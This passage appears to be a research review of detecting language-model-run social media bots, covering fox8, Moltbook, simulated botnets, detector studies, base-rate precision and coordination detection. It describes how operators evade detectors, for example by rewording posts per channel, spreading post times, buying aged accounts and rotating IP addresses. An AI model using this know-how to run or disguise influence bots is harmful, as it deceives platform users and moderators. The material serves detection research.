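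In samples from three real datasets, links from people to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of all links. The 0% is from the 2015 data, where the bots were purchased followers that nobody in the sample had a reason to follow. Real data can therefore also lack links from people to bots, but their absence is a poor way to identify bots that hold conversations.

### Are simulated bots realistic?

In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) combined manual work with language models to create bot personas, posts and interactions, then compared the resulting networks with data on real bots and people. The simulated networks differed from those of real bots and real people in both their structure and the language of their posts. Simulated bots can therefore differ from people and still not resemble the bots that a detector would meet in practice.

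Studies of other artificial networks support the same conclusion. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* found that the number of connections per account is distributed differently on Chirper than in human networks, and tentatively attributes this to different following habits. Bu and colleagues found that in OASIS, EvoBot and BotSim-24, fewer than 2% of pairs of accounts were connected by any chain of links. In Facebook's network, which they used as the human comparison, about 92% of pairs were within five links of each other.

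EvoBot's simulated bots were much less connected to each other than the bots in fox8, a real botnet. Counting only followers within the botnet, most EvoBot accounts had one and none had more than four, while fox8 accounts had almost 14 each. A detector that looks for isolated accounts would do well on EvoBot but could easily miss fox8, and one that looks for dense clusters might do the opposite.

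The errors can make simulated bots either easier or harder to detect than real ones. Disconnected networks and missing replies make them too easy for network detectors to catch. The bots in BotSim-24 are probably harder for profile-based detectors to catch than many real bots, because the designers had studied those detectors and chose profile statistics to defeat them. Some real operators have been much less careful, such as the one behind the pro-Trump network that posted only replies.

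The choice of language model also matters. OASIS used GPT-3.5, BotSim-24 used GPT-4o-mini, and the main GraphMind dataset used a version of Qwen3 small enough to run on a single graphics card. Newer models would probably write more convincing posts and plan better networks, but they would not automatically give an account a longer history or more followers, which many of the older detectors measure.

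### What the missing experiment would need

The missing experiment should not be difficult to run. The purchased followers and the fox8 accounts are both public, and MGDIL has already put profile data from both into one format. A detector trained on the 2015 data alone would need only the counts and profile fields that the two datasets share.

The published averages suggest that the classifier would miss many fox8 accounts. The average fox8 account, with 74 followers, 150 posts and many replies, would pass the three best single rules from the 2015 study. Its ratio of friends to squared followers was about 0.026, which is 54 times lower than the average purchased follower's in that study (1.4) and more than 40 times higher than the average person's (0.0006). The result would therefore depend heavily on where the classifier put its cut-off.

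Low recall would still not show that using ChatGPT helped the accounts evade the detector, because none of these counts depends on who wrote the posts. Showing that would require a comparison with a matched botnet that didn't use a language model, as it would for Botometer's failure on fox8. The experiment would also need quiet human accounts from 2023, to check that the detector wasn't simply flagging every account that rarely posts.

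## Which account features does a language model change?

A language model can help an account evade a detector only by changing something the detector measures. How much it can change depends on what the operator uses it for. ChatGPT apparently only wrote text for the fox8 accounts, while in the influence-for-hire operation that Anthropic described, Claude also chose some of the accounts' actions.

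| Feature | If the model only writes | If it also chooses actions | Ways to change it without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, repetition, hashtags | Changes | Changes | Copying or rewording other people's posts |
| Name and biography | Changes if the model writes them | Same | Typing or copying them |
| Share of replies | No direct change | Changes | A script |
| Timing | Little or no change | Changes within a schedule | Random delays |
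| Number of friends | No change | Changes | A script |
| Followers and returned follows | Only if other users respond | Same, unless the bots follow each other | Buying followers, mutual following |
| Account age | No change | No change | Buying an older account |

### What the model writes

A language model directly changes the features that detectors compute from text, and the operator's instructions determine how. Some accounts in the network that Linvill and Warren studied posted parts of their instructions by mistake. One of these posts mentions an instruction to use no hashtags or emojis, while other posts from the same network end in several hashtags. An operator can therefore control the number of hashtags, a common content feature, with a few words in the instructions. Links are harder to avoid, because an account that promotes a website eventually has to link to it, whether a person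 or a model writes the posts.

Accounts run by language models can still post repetitive text. Moltbook, a platform like Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1% of the messages from the platform's first three and a half days were exact duplicates, and that one message appeared 2,623 times. A detector that simply looked for repeated posts would have found many.

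Language models may not have written all of these duplicates. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) notes that a security flaw let people post as any agent, and that four accounts produced 32% of all comments over two weeks. Agents on Moltbook also have no reason to hide that they are automated. An operator who wanted to avoid repetition could produce far fewer duplicates, but would have to check for them.

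A language model can generate a bot's name and biography, which an operator can fill in with anything, but not its follower count or registration date, which the platform records. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) credits language models with letting bots generate human-like account metadata, but that is true only of the fields an operator can fill in.

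A convincing biography may not help a bot evade detection much. In the older Twitter data that Katyal used, 89% of the bots already had a biography, compared with 86% of the humans. Only a minority of Linvill and Warren's 686 accounts had one, although the operator had a model that could have written one for every account.

A detector could also compare the biography with the posts. On the all-AI platform Chirper, posts matched profiles far more often than people's posts do. But *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 97.9% of Moltbook agents never posted in a community that matched their biography. The two measures differ, but they suggest that the match depends on how the platform and the operators set up the accounts, not just on the use of a language model.

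### What the model does

Before language models, a script could reply to strangers, but its replies would often have been irrelevant. A model makes relevant replies easier to produce, so operators have more reason to have their accounts reply. The operator can still set how often an account replies. Both the fox8 operator and the operator of the network that Linvill and Warren described used language models for the wording, but replies made up 36% of the average fox8 account's recent tweets and all of the other network's posts. Any account that replies also passes the old rule of mentioning another user at least once, whatever its replies say.

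Agents on Moltbook choose which posts to comment on, but they still return each other's replies less often than people do. Holtz found that 6.5% of comments received a reply. When one agent had replied to another, the other had replied back in 19.7% of cases, compared with 30% to 70% in some human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected 40 days of data, put reciprocity at 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Their figure may be lower than Holtz's because they covered a longer period or counted interactions differently.

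An agent's choices may also closely follow the operator's rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes an instruction file that directs agents on Moltbook to fetch the 25 newest posts, find three that interest them, comment, and upvote whatever they find interesting. They should then follow any agent whose content they have upvoted several times. The model decides which posts are interesting, but the file sets how many it looks for and when upvotes lead to a follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as staying on topic, until it was made an explicit step in their checklist. A detector that counts follows or comments would therefore partly measure the effect of the checklist.

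Timing shows the same division of labour. Most Moltbook agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. The agent then decides whether to post. Li measured how regular the posts were with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the time between posts / average time between posts

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of scheduled posting. Another 54.8% had a CoV above 1, which Li attributed to people prompting their agents by hand.

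An agent can post irregularly without human intervention, though. If it posts with the same probability p each time it wakes, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time would therefore have a CoV of 0.71 and fall into Li's middle group. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted every four hours before and after the shutdown would have a CoV of about 1.1 if the gap counts as an interval, high enough to be classed as human-influenced. The share of scheduled agents may therefore be higher than 15.3%.

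A model that often decides not to post could make an account's timing look less mechanical, but so could a script that tosses a coin each time it wakes to decide whether to post. The coefficient of variation of the script's posting intervals would also be 0.71. *TRACE-Bot*, by contrast, explains that it relies on language-model bots often acting at more regular intervals than people, but that regularity depends on how someone writes the scheduler.

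### What the platform and other users decide

An account can follow as many others as the platform allows, but it cannot make real people follow it. Better writing might attract them, though Linvill and Warren saw little sign of this. The network's 130,000 posts received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, about one reaction for every 23 posts. A model might do better if it ran an account with its own subject and audience instead of only replying to other people's posts.

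Bots can also follow each other. Bu and colleagues had a language model plan such follows in a simulation, but the fox8 operator apparently used preset rules. Follows between bots can raise the share of an account's follows that are returned, which was at most 3.9% for the purchased followers. For fox8 this share could be anything up to 53%, since the accounts had 74 followers on average and followed 140 others. If all the follows inside the botnet were mutual, they alone would give a share of almost 10%. Yang and Menczer collected the lists needed to calculate the real share but did not publish it.

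A language model cannot change an account's creation date. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, while the accounts Linvill and Warren studied first posted in 2024. In the pro-Trump reply network, about 80% of the accounts dated from September or October 2024, according to The Insider. All three networks used language models, so a detector that relies on account age could easily flag the two newer networks and miss fox8.

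### Three average accounts

The table compares the average fox8 account with the average purchased follower and the average human in the 2015 study. The last three rows are rules from Camisani-Calzolari's checklist.

| | Purchased follower | fox8 account | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 18 | 74 | 916 |
| Friends | 451 | 140 | 466 |
| Posts | 61 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Friends ÷ followers² | 1.4 | 0.026 | 0.0006 |
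| At least 30 followers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| At least 50 posts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Followers × 2 at least as high as friends? | No (36 against 451) | Yes (148 against 140) | Yes (1,832 against 466) |

The fox8 account passes the last rule only just.

A seller could give the average purchased follower the same following, follower and post counts as the average fox8 account without using a language model. The seller would have to make it unfollow 311 accounts, have 56 others from the same stock follow it, and make it post 89 more times. The posts could be copied quotations, like those of the Rome bots.

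Averages can illustrate such differences but can't be used to classify individual accounts. The purchased followers' average post count passes the rule of 50 posts, yet Cresci and colleagues found that 81% of these accounts failed it. A few very active accounts had raised the average.

The squared ratio is even more sensitive. If two accounts have 140 friends each, and one has 10 followers and the other 138, they average 74 followers, like fox8, but their squared ratios are 1.4 and 0.007. The first looks like the average purchased follower. Fox8 accounts varied a good deal, especially in how many accounts they followed, so some probably fail rules that the average account passes.

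### Katyal's case for account history

Katyal argues that detectors should rely mainly on features that are hard to fake, such as an account's age and past behaviour. An operator can have a model rewrite every post for almost nothing, but can't edit the platform's record of when the account opened or how it has behaved since.

Katyal trained random forests on 2,432 Twitter accounts collected in 2017 and 2018, 43% of which were bots. The cross-validated AUC was 0.977 with 24 features based mainly on account history, 0.830 with 12 content features, and 0.981 with both sets.

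Katyal's comparison is uneven because the content features come only from the biography and a single post, including its length and the number of links, hashtags and mentions. A detector can't tell from one post whether an account repeats itself. Cresci and colleagues had many posts per account, and in their data the use of mentions (information gain 0.752) and hashtags (0.677) was more informative than account age (0.539). Katyal's result therefore shows that account history is more useful than one post, but not that it is more useful than content in general.

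The history features are also easier to change than Katyal suggests. Thirteen of the 24 describe the profile fields or the characters in the account's names. In the forest that used all the features, the five most important were account age, the number of friends, friends per day, the ratio of posts to likes, and the ratio of friends to followers. An operator cannot change the account's age but can change the other four by following, unfollowing or liking.

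Katyal next simulated an operator who uses a language model, but did not run one. A program edited the bots' posts in the test set of 730 accounts. It limited links, hashtags and mentions to numbers typical of the human posts, removed long runs of capital letters, and shortened strings of exclamation or question marks. The content detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785.

In a more extreme version, the program left the posts unchanged and replaced the bots' content features with values drawn from the human accounts. The AUC then fell to 0.466. The content detector was probably just guessing, as one would expect when the bots' values came from humans, although Katyal describes the result as well below chance. With 314 bots and 416 humans, a detector that guesses would score between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of tests.

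The AUC of the history detector stayed at 0.981 throughout. It could not have changed, because the program altered only text features and no history feature depends on the text of a post. The experiment was therefore not needed to show that rewriting posts does not affect this detector.

The fall to 0.785 was the only one of the three results not settled in advance, and it may understate the effect a real model could have on richer content features. Katyal points out that a model would also change the vocabulary and phrasing, but this detector measured neither, so those changes would not have affected it.

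Katyal also calls the detector that uses both sets of features "statistically indistinguishable" from the one that uses history alone. The difference was significant in the paper's own test (p = 0.008), although the AUCs differ by only 0.0035. At a threshold of 0.5, adding content reduced the humans flagged from 14 to 9 and the bots missed from 37 to 32. If one account in fifty were a bot, precision would rise from about 35% to 46%. These estimates are based on very few errors, but a gain of that size would matter to a moderator.

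### Which humans, and which bots?

Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts in Katyal's data and 1% of the bots. At the time, it mostly verified well-known people and organisations, so the human accounts were far from typical. The typical follower count, calculated from the average logarithm, was about 9,800 for the humans and about 175 for the bots. A detector could do well on this dataset by learning to recognise famous accounts.

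The bots also followed far fewer accounts than the followers bought in 2013, typically about 18 compared with an average of 451. A bot with 18 friends and 175 followers has a squared ratio (friends divided by the square of followers) of 0.0006, the same as the average human in the 2015 study. A cut-off on this ratio that worked for the purchased followers would therefore classify the typical bot in Katyal's data as human. "Account history" covers several measurements, and the values that indicate a bot can differ completely between datasets.

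Katyal also tried the detector on a public sample of 100 unlabelled accounts from TwiBot-20. It gave 16 of them a score above 0.5. The highest scores went to accounts with almost no followers or posts, which Katyal took to suggest that the detector also works on new data. But more than half of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots. If the sample has a similar share, the detector caught fewer than a third of its bots, even if all 16 accounts were bots.

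### Badges and old accounts for sale

X began selling verification in late 2022, so a badge no longer shows that an account belongs to somebody well known. A few of the accounts in Linvill and Warren's network had badges, which a detector trained on older data would count as evidence that the accounts were human.

Katyal acknowledges this problem. Retraining the history detector without the six profile features, which include verification, lowered its AUC only from 0.981 to 0.980. This suggests that a new detector can do without those features, but it doesn't show how an existing one performs when bots buy verification badges. The data also still includes the famous humans, whose follower counts and account ages make them easy to identify.

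Operators can also buy older accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts on sale across 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024, including 3,319 on X. The median asking price for an X account was $17. The 814 X accounts with visible profiles had a median of 2,752 followers, and some dated from 2010. If an account with that many followers followed 140 others, its squared ratio would be 0.00002, about one-thirtieth of the average human's in the 2015 study.

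Over 70% of the visible accounts on the five platforms in the study were less than three and a half years old. The accounts with thousands of followers may have cost more than $17.

The trade in accounts seems to be growing. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) reports 25,404 listings on one marketplace, Fameswap, where an earlier study had found 3,112 between 2019 and 2021. However, a listing does not show that an account was sold, and the researchers could identify only 2,930 transactions through the site's payment service.

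Buying 1,140 accounts, the number in fox8, would cost about $19,000 at $17 each. The merchants that Thomas and colleagues monitored in 2012 and 2013 typically charged four cents per account, or $46 for the same number. The prices are over a decade apart and the products differ, but the comparison supports part of Katyal's argument. A detector that uses age and followers can make a botnet much more expensive, though it can't stop an operator who is willing to pay.

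Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes in such accounts, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of political messages. This might work, but Katyal did not test it, and it would require the account's past posts. A buyer could evade this check by choosing an account with few posts or by deleting its old ones.

### History features against fox8

In 2023, Yang and Menczer published fox8-23, a dataset of language-model bots that they had checked by hand. Katyal later wrote, without mentioning fox8-23, that no public dataset of confirmed language-model bots with manual labels existed. Whether the bots in fox8-23 count as "confirmed" is arguable, because Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written every post.

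The fox8 accounts would have been a hard test for the detector. In Katyal's data, the average human account was about 6.6 years old and the average bot 3.9. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, so account age, the detector's most important feature, would have made them look human. The average fox8 account had 140 friends, which is between the typical values for bots and humans, and 74 followers. Of these three features, only the follower count clearly resembled a bot's.

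Botometer already used profile features when it missed nearly all of the fox8 bots, but it combined them with content and network features, so its low recall doesn't show which features failed. Qiao and colleagues' random forest allows a more direct comparison because it used only profile data, and it also missed the great majority of the fox8 bots. ChatGPT had not altered the age or follower count of any of these accounts. The features were as resistant to rewriting as Katyal says, but the random forest still missed the accounts because their profile values differed from those it had learned to associate with bots.

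MGDIL found most of the fox8 bots with the same kind of data, so profile features can help. But a high score on bots from 2017 is not enough to show that a particular detector will catch accounts like those in fox8. Katyal's code is public, and running the trained detector on fox8 would be a much better test than editing the hashtags in old posts.

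## Can retraining or other kinds of evidence restore detection?

Detectors can learn to recognise fox8, the 2023 botnet that used ChatGPT, if their training data include some of its accounts. The detector described in *TRACE-Bot* was 98.46% accurate on fox8-23, a public dataset of the botnet's accounts and an equal number of human accounts, and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24, a simulated botnet built from Reddit data. These scores may not carry over to other datasets, because older detectors scored about as well on purchased followers and then failed elsewhere.

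### Training on the new bots

TRACE-Bot uses three kinds of data about an account:

- Profile data, such as the name, biography, registration date, follower and post counts, verification, and privacy and language settings.
- A string of letters recording whether each action was an original post, a repost or a reply. The detector measures how far the string compresses.
- Scores from two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote each post. The detector uses the average, spread, highest and lowest scores, and the share of posts with high scores.

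GPT-2, an early language model, turns the profile text into numbers. A small neural network processes the other data, and another combines the results into a verdict. The researchers built a separate version for each dataset, using a random 60% of the accounts for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They also ran 11 other detectors on the same data, and the table gives the accuracy of five of them.

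| Detector | What it uses | fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRuler | Fixed rules, for example on posting frequency | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Pasricha and Hayes | Compressed strings of actions | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| Mou and Lee | Hand-designed features and a neural network | 96.2% | 63.0% |
| BotMoE | Profiles, posts and network | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| CACL | A graph of accounts | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| TRACE-Bot | All three kinds of data | 98.5% | 97.5% |
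| TRACE-Bot, profile data only | Profiles | 98.5% | 99.0% |

BotRuler flagged almost every account. Mou and Lee's 2020 detector came within about two points of TRACE-Bot on fox8-23. Hand-designed features can therefore still help separate the bots from the people in that dataset, which fits MGDIL's success using profile data alone. Most of the older designs did much worse on BotSim-24, whose makers copied real users' activity statistics.

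Profile data alone (last row) did as well as the full detector on fox8-23 and slightly better on BotSim-24, so the action strings and the scores for generated text added nothing measurable. The BotSim-24 result is surprising because the profile-based detectors in the original BotSim study reached only 71% to 78%. TRACE-Bot also reads the wording of profiles, which the simulation had to invent for its bots, and that wording may have made them easier to detect.

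On fox8-23, it may also be possible to tell from a profile when it was collected. Yang and Menczer downloaded the bot profiles in 2023 but took the human profiles from datasets dated 2017 to 2019. TRACE-Bot uses the location-sharing field, which Twitter began to return as "false" for every account in 2019. If fox8-23 stores the human profiles as they were when first collected, a value of "true" would mark a profile as old, and therefore human, whatever the account did. *TRACE-Bot* does not report how much the detector relies on this field.

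The test bots in fox8-23 also come from the same botnet as the training bots. The published scores imply that TRACE-Bot missed three of 228 bots and flagged four of 228 people. When trained on a tenth of the labelled training accounts, about 140, it reached an F1 of 0.90. The LOBO models similarly learned to recognise a new botnet from a few dozen examples. This is useful for finding the rest of fox8, but these results don't show how well the detector would work on another operator's accounts.

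The BotSim-24 test may also contain a mistake. *TRACE-Bot* lists 1,000 people and 1,906 bots, nearly the reverse of the 1,907 people and 1,000 bots that the dataset's makers describe. If the researchers swapped the labels, the accuracy is unaffected, but the published recall of 99.5% is the share of people recognised as people, and the detector caught 95.5% of the bots.

### Old bots with new text

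In *BotDMM*, Duan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave their detector the harder task of sorting accounts into people, traditional bots and language-model bots. It combines profile data, posts and the follow network with diagrams of each sentence's meaning, because sentences with similar wording can differ in structure. It was 88.3% accurate, compared with 50.0% for a random forest that used profile and activity data and 57.5% for the 20-feature detector that Yang, Varol and colleagues developed through data selection.

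But to make the language-model bots in this test, Duan and colleagues took 3,000 bots from TwiBot-20 and replaced their posts and biographies with text from Chirper, the all-AI platform. The accounts kept their old follower counts and registration dates, so a detector that looks only at such data can't tell them from the other bots. The low scores of the two older detectors were therefore partly a result of how the dataset was made. The better detectors may also have learned to recognise text from Chirper, whose accounts often post about their assigned identities.

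On BotSim-24, which has only people and language-model bots, BotDMM was 95.4% accurate. The two older detectors reached 75.6% and 71.4%, while always answering "human" would have scored about 66%. BotMoE reached 89.7% in this study but only 66.3% in *TRACE-Bot*, on the same dataset. The two teams split the data differently, but a 23-point gap suggests the baseline scores depend heavily on how each team set up the older detectors, so those scores are a poor measure of how much the new designs improve on the old ones.

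### From one dataset to another

No known study trains an account detector on fox8-23 and tests it on BotSim-24, or the other way round. The closest work is by Trokhymovych and colleagues, who trained text detectors on simulated impersonations of Reddit and Telegram users and tested them on fox8-23. They also tested two detectors trained on other collections of generated text. The table gives the AUC for single messages.

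| Text detector | Test data from its own collection | fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| Detector trained on the MultiSocial dataset | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues' mBERT model | 0.961 | 0.720 |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues' RoBERTa model | 0.969 | 0.714 |

All four performed much worse on the unfamiliar botnet, as detectors trained on account features had on unfamiliar datasets. Averaging the scores over whole accounts recovered much of the loss. Of the team's two models, RoBERTa did better on the team's own data, but mBERT did better on whole fox8 accounts (0.989 against 0.972). Testing on only one collection would have led the team to choose the weaker model for the other.

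Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that detectors will need continuous retraining on text from new models. Researchers can generate that text themselves, but an account detector also needs examples of how operators set up and run their accounts. Those examples usually become available only after somebody has found a botnet by other means, as happened with fox8.

Better tests would at least show how far a retrained detector can be trusted. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends training on older data and testing on newer data, and training on one platform and testing on another. It also recommends including people who post as often as bots but show no sign of coordination, so that a detector can't succeed just by flagging busy accounts. For detectors trained on purchased followers, it matters more to include people who hardly ever post, so that a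 detector can't succeed just by flagging quiet accounts.

### When bots are rare

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Katyal's account-history detector caught 88.2% of the bots in its test data and flagged 3.4% of the people. Suppose it had the same error rates on 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are bots:

- Bots caught: 1,000 × 0.882 = 882.
- People flagged: 99,000 × 0.034 = 3,366.
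- Precision: 882 / (882 + 3,366) = about 21%.

If 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts were bots, four out of five flagged accounts would belong to people. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, would be 74% with 10,000 bots and 2.5% with 100. To reach 90% precision with 1,000 bots, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in a thousand.

TRACE-Bot has the same problem despite its accuracy of 98.46%. It wrongly flagged 1.75% of the people in fox8-23, so if one account in a hundred were a bot, its precision would be about 36%. The 1.75% figure is based on only four false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.4%, which would put precision between about 67% and 18%. Ordinary users may also differ from the people in fox8-23, as Yang and Menczer found when their text-based method flagged 41% of a random sample of accounts.

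A detector can reduce false alarms by giving no verdict on doubtful accounts. Giroux and colleagues built a neural network that estimates how uncertain each of its scores is. It classifies an account only if the score differs from 0.5 by more than three times the estimated uncertainty. They trained and tested it on Twitter accounts collected between 2017 and 2019, so the results don't cover language-model accounts. With Botometer's features, the network caught 93.8% of bots and flagged 6.1% of people when it had to classify every account. When it could withhold a verdict, it caught 96.8% of the bots it classified and flagged 2.5% of the people.

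In a set of 100,000 accounts that includes 1,000 bots, withholding verdicts would raise precision from about 13% to 28%. But the network would leave about 10,300 accounts undecided, only 121 of them bots. Someone would have to collect more data on these accounts or leave the bots among them undetected. If the undecided bots are counted as missed, recall would fall from 94% to 85%.

The same detector is much more precise where bots are common. About 24% of the accounts that Yang and Menczer found by searching for "as an AI language model" were probably bots. If a detector with Katyal's error rates examined only accounts from that search, its precision would be about 89%, assuming that the error rates stayed the same. It therefore helps to find a suspicious group before examining individual accounts.

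### Looking for coordination

One way to find such a group is to look for accounts that act together. Coordination detectors compare accounts with one another, as digital DNA did with strings of actions. They count how often two accounts share the same link, post the same text or act at the same moment, then connect the pairs that do so unusually often and look for clusters. This method does not require labelled bots or the classification of any account on its own.

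The counts need adjusting for how much each account posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, used this formula for the strength of the tie between accounts A and B:

tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by A × posts by B)

Suppose two news outlets post 5,000 times each and have 300 matching pairs because they cover the same events. Their tie is 300/5,000 = 0.06. Two campaign accounts with 100 posts each and 20 matching pairs have a tie of 20/100 = 0.2. Without the adjustment, the outlets would look more coordinated than the campaign, as happened in the team's first tests.

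Yang and Menczer concluded that coordination could reveal the fox8 accounts. The accounts shared links, followed each other and promoted similar hashtags, and replies connected 1,036 of the 1,140 in a single network. The shared links are weak evidence because the researchers had used them to select the accounts, but they had not used the follows or replies. They also warned that these signals might not reveal other botnets.

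Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how easily an operator can avoid such detectors. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025, then added invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote all the campaign posts. Each campaign channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four that promoted a fictional claim.

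| What the detector matches | Campaign it catches | AUC | Campaign that is harder to catch | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel posts its own rewording | 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts carry a shared link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | Uninformative |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Channels post within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Channels spread their posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
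| Similar words within six hours | Rewordings that repeat an invented name | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no distinctive name | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can evade the first of these detectors by using a language model to reword a message for every channel, which takes almost no effort. Evading the next two doesn't require a language model, since any operator can drop the link or delay the posts. The detector that compares meaning was the hardest to evade. It uses a model that turns posts into numbers, giving similar numbers to posts with similar meanings, and it recognised campaigns even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

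In quiet campaigns, the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious included at most one campaign channel on average, despite an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest of these campaigns, the detector would also have to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about 32. Its precision would be about 20%.

Those false alarms varied by group. The detector flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis classed as alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector based on similar wording, tested during the war with Iran, instead flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, but the likely reason is general: channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements resemble a campaign. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating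 the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) similarly notes that viral trends and memes can align many people's behaviour without anyone organising it.

Coordination detectors also depend on ordinary accounts being different from each other. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a simulation in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too, the AUC of the meaning-based detector fell from 1.00 to about 0.6 for the same kind of campaign. The campaign channels published more cover posts in the simulation, which explains part of the fall. But the simulated ordinary channels' similarity scores were also about 40 times higher than those of real ones, because they all used one model and reacted to the same headlines. If people let language models write more of their posts, campaigns may become harder to detect, although people would use different models and write about different things.

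In another simulation, the language-model accounts in a campaign were easy to tell apart from the others. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, gave ten accounts the goal of promoting a candidate and a hashtag, but no instructions on how to coordinate, and placed them among 40 accounts that imitated ordinary users. Even when the ten weren't given the identities of their allies, 82% of their reposts were of each other's posts. When they were, the share rose to 96%.

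The average similarity between the campaign accounts' posts was about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary accounts. The campaign accounts also reposted the same material roughly three times as consistently. So accounts that choose their own actions can leave traces of coordination just because they share a goal. But Orlando and colleagues neither told the accounts to avoid detection nor ran a detector on them. A fifth of all accounts also belonged to the campaign, far more than one would expect on a real platform.

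There is little real-world evidence since fox8, mainly Alethea's report that its software had more trouble finding part of the pro-Trump reply network because the wording varied. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) adds that researchers often analyse campaigns only afterwards, and that their methods are hard to use in real time and may not work on new tactics. Coordination detectors compare accounts with each other, so they cannot detect a language-model account that works alone.

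### What the platform can see

Platforms have evidence that does not depend on what an account writes or whom it follows.

| Evidence | Platform | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts and profiles | Yes | Yes, but X charges high prices for bulk access |
| Follows, replies and reposts | Yes | Partly, with the same limits |
| Login times, internet addresses and devices | Yes | No |
| Email addresses and phone numbers used to register | Yes | No |
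| Payments for verification | Yes | Only the resulting badge |

If 1,140 accounts logged in from the same 20 phones, the platform could link them without reading their posts, so better writing would not hide the connection. A shared IP address is weaker evidence, since everyone in a university or office may use the same one. Payment details could also link accounts.

Such evidence worked more than a decade ago, when Thomas and colleagues used registration traces to find accounts for sale. But no known study reports how well logins, devices or payments identify accounts run by language models. Operators also try to disguise these traces. For example, the operator of the Malaysian network regularly changed the accounts' cookies and internet addresses.

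A platform can also question an account's owner before acting against the account. Yang and Menczer suggest that regulators could require platforms to make owners prove that a post is organic before it reaches a large audience. False alarms would then do less harm, because the 3,366 people in the example above would face an annoying question instead of a suspension. Trokhymovych and colleagues also say that nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any penalty. Questioning owners only works if software can't answer the question, though, and Giroux and colleagues note that AI is already getting past tests meant to prove that a user is human.
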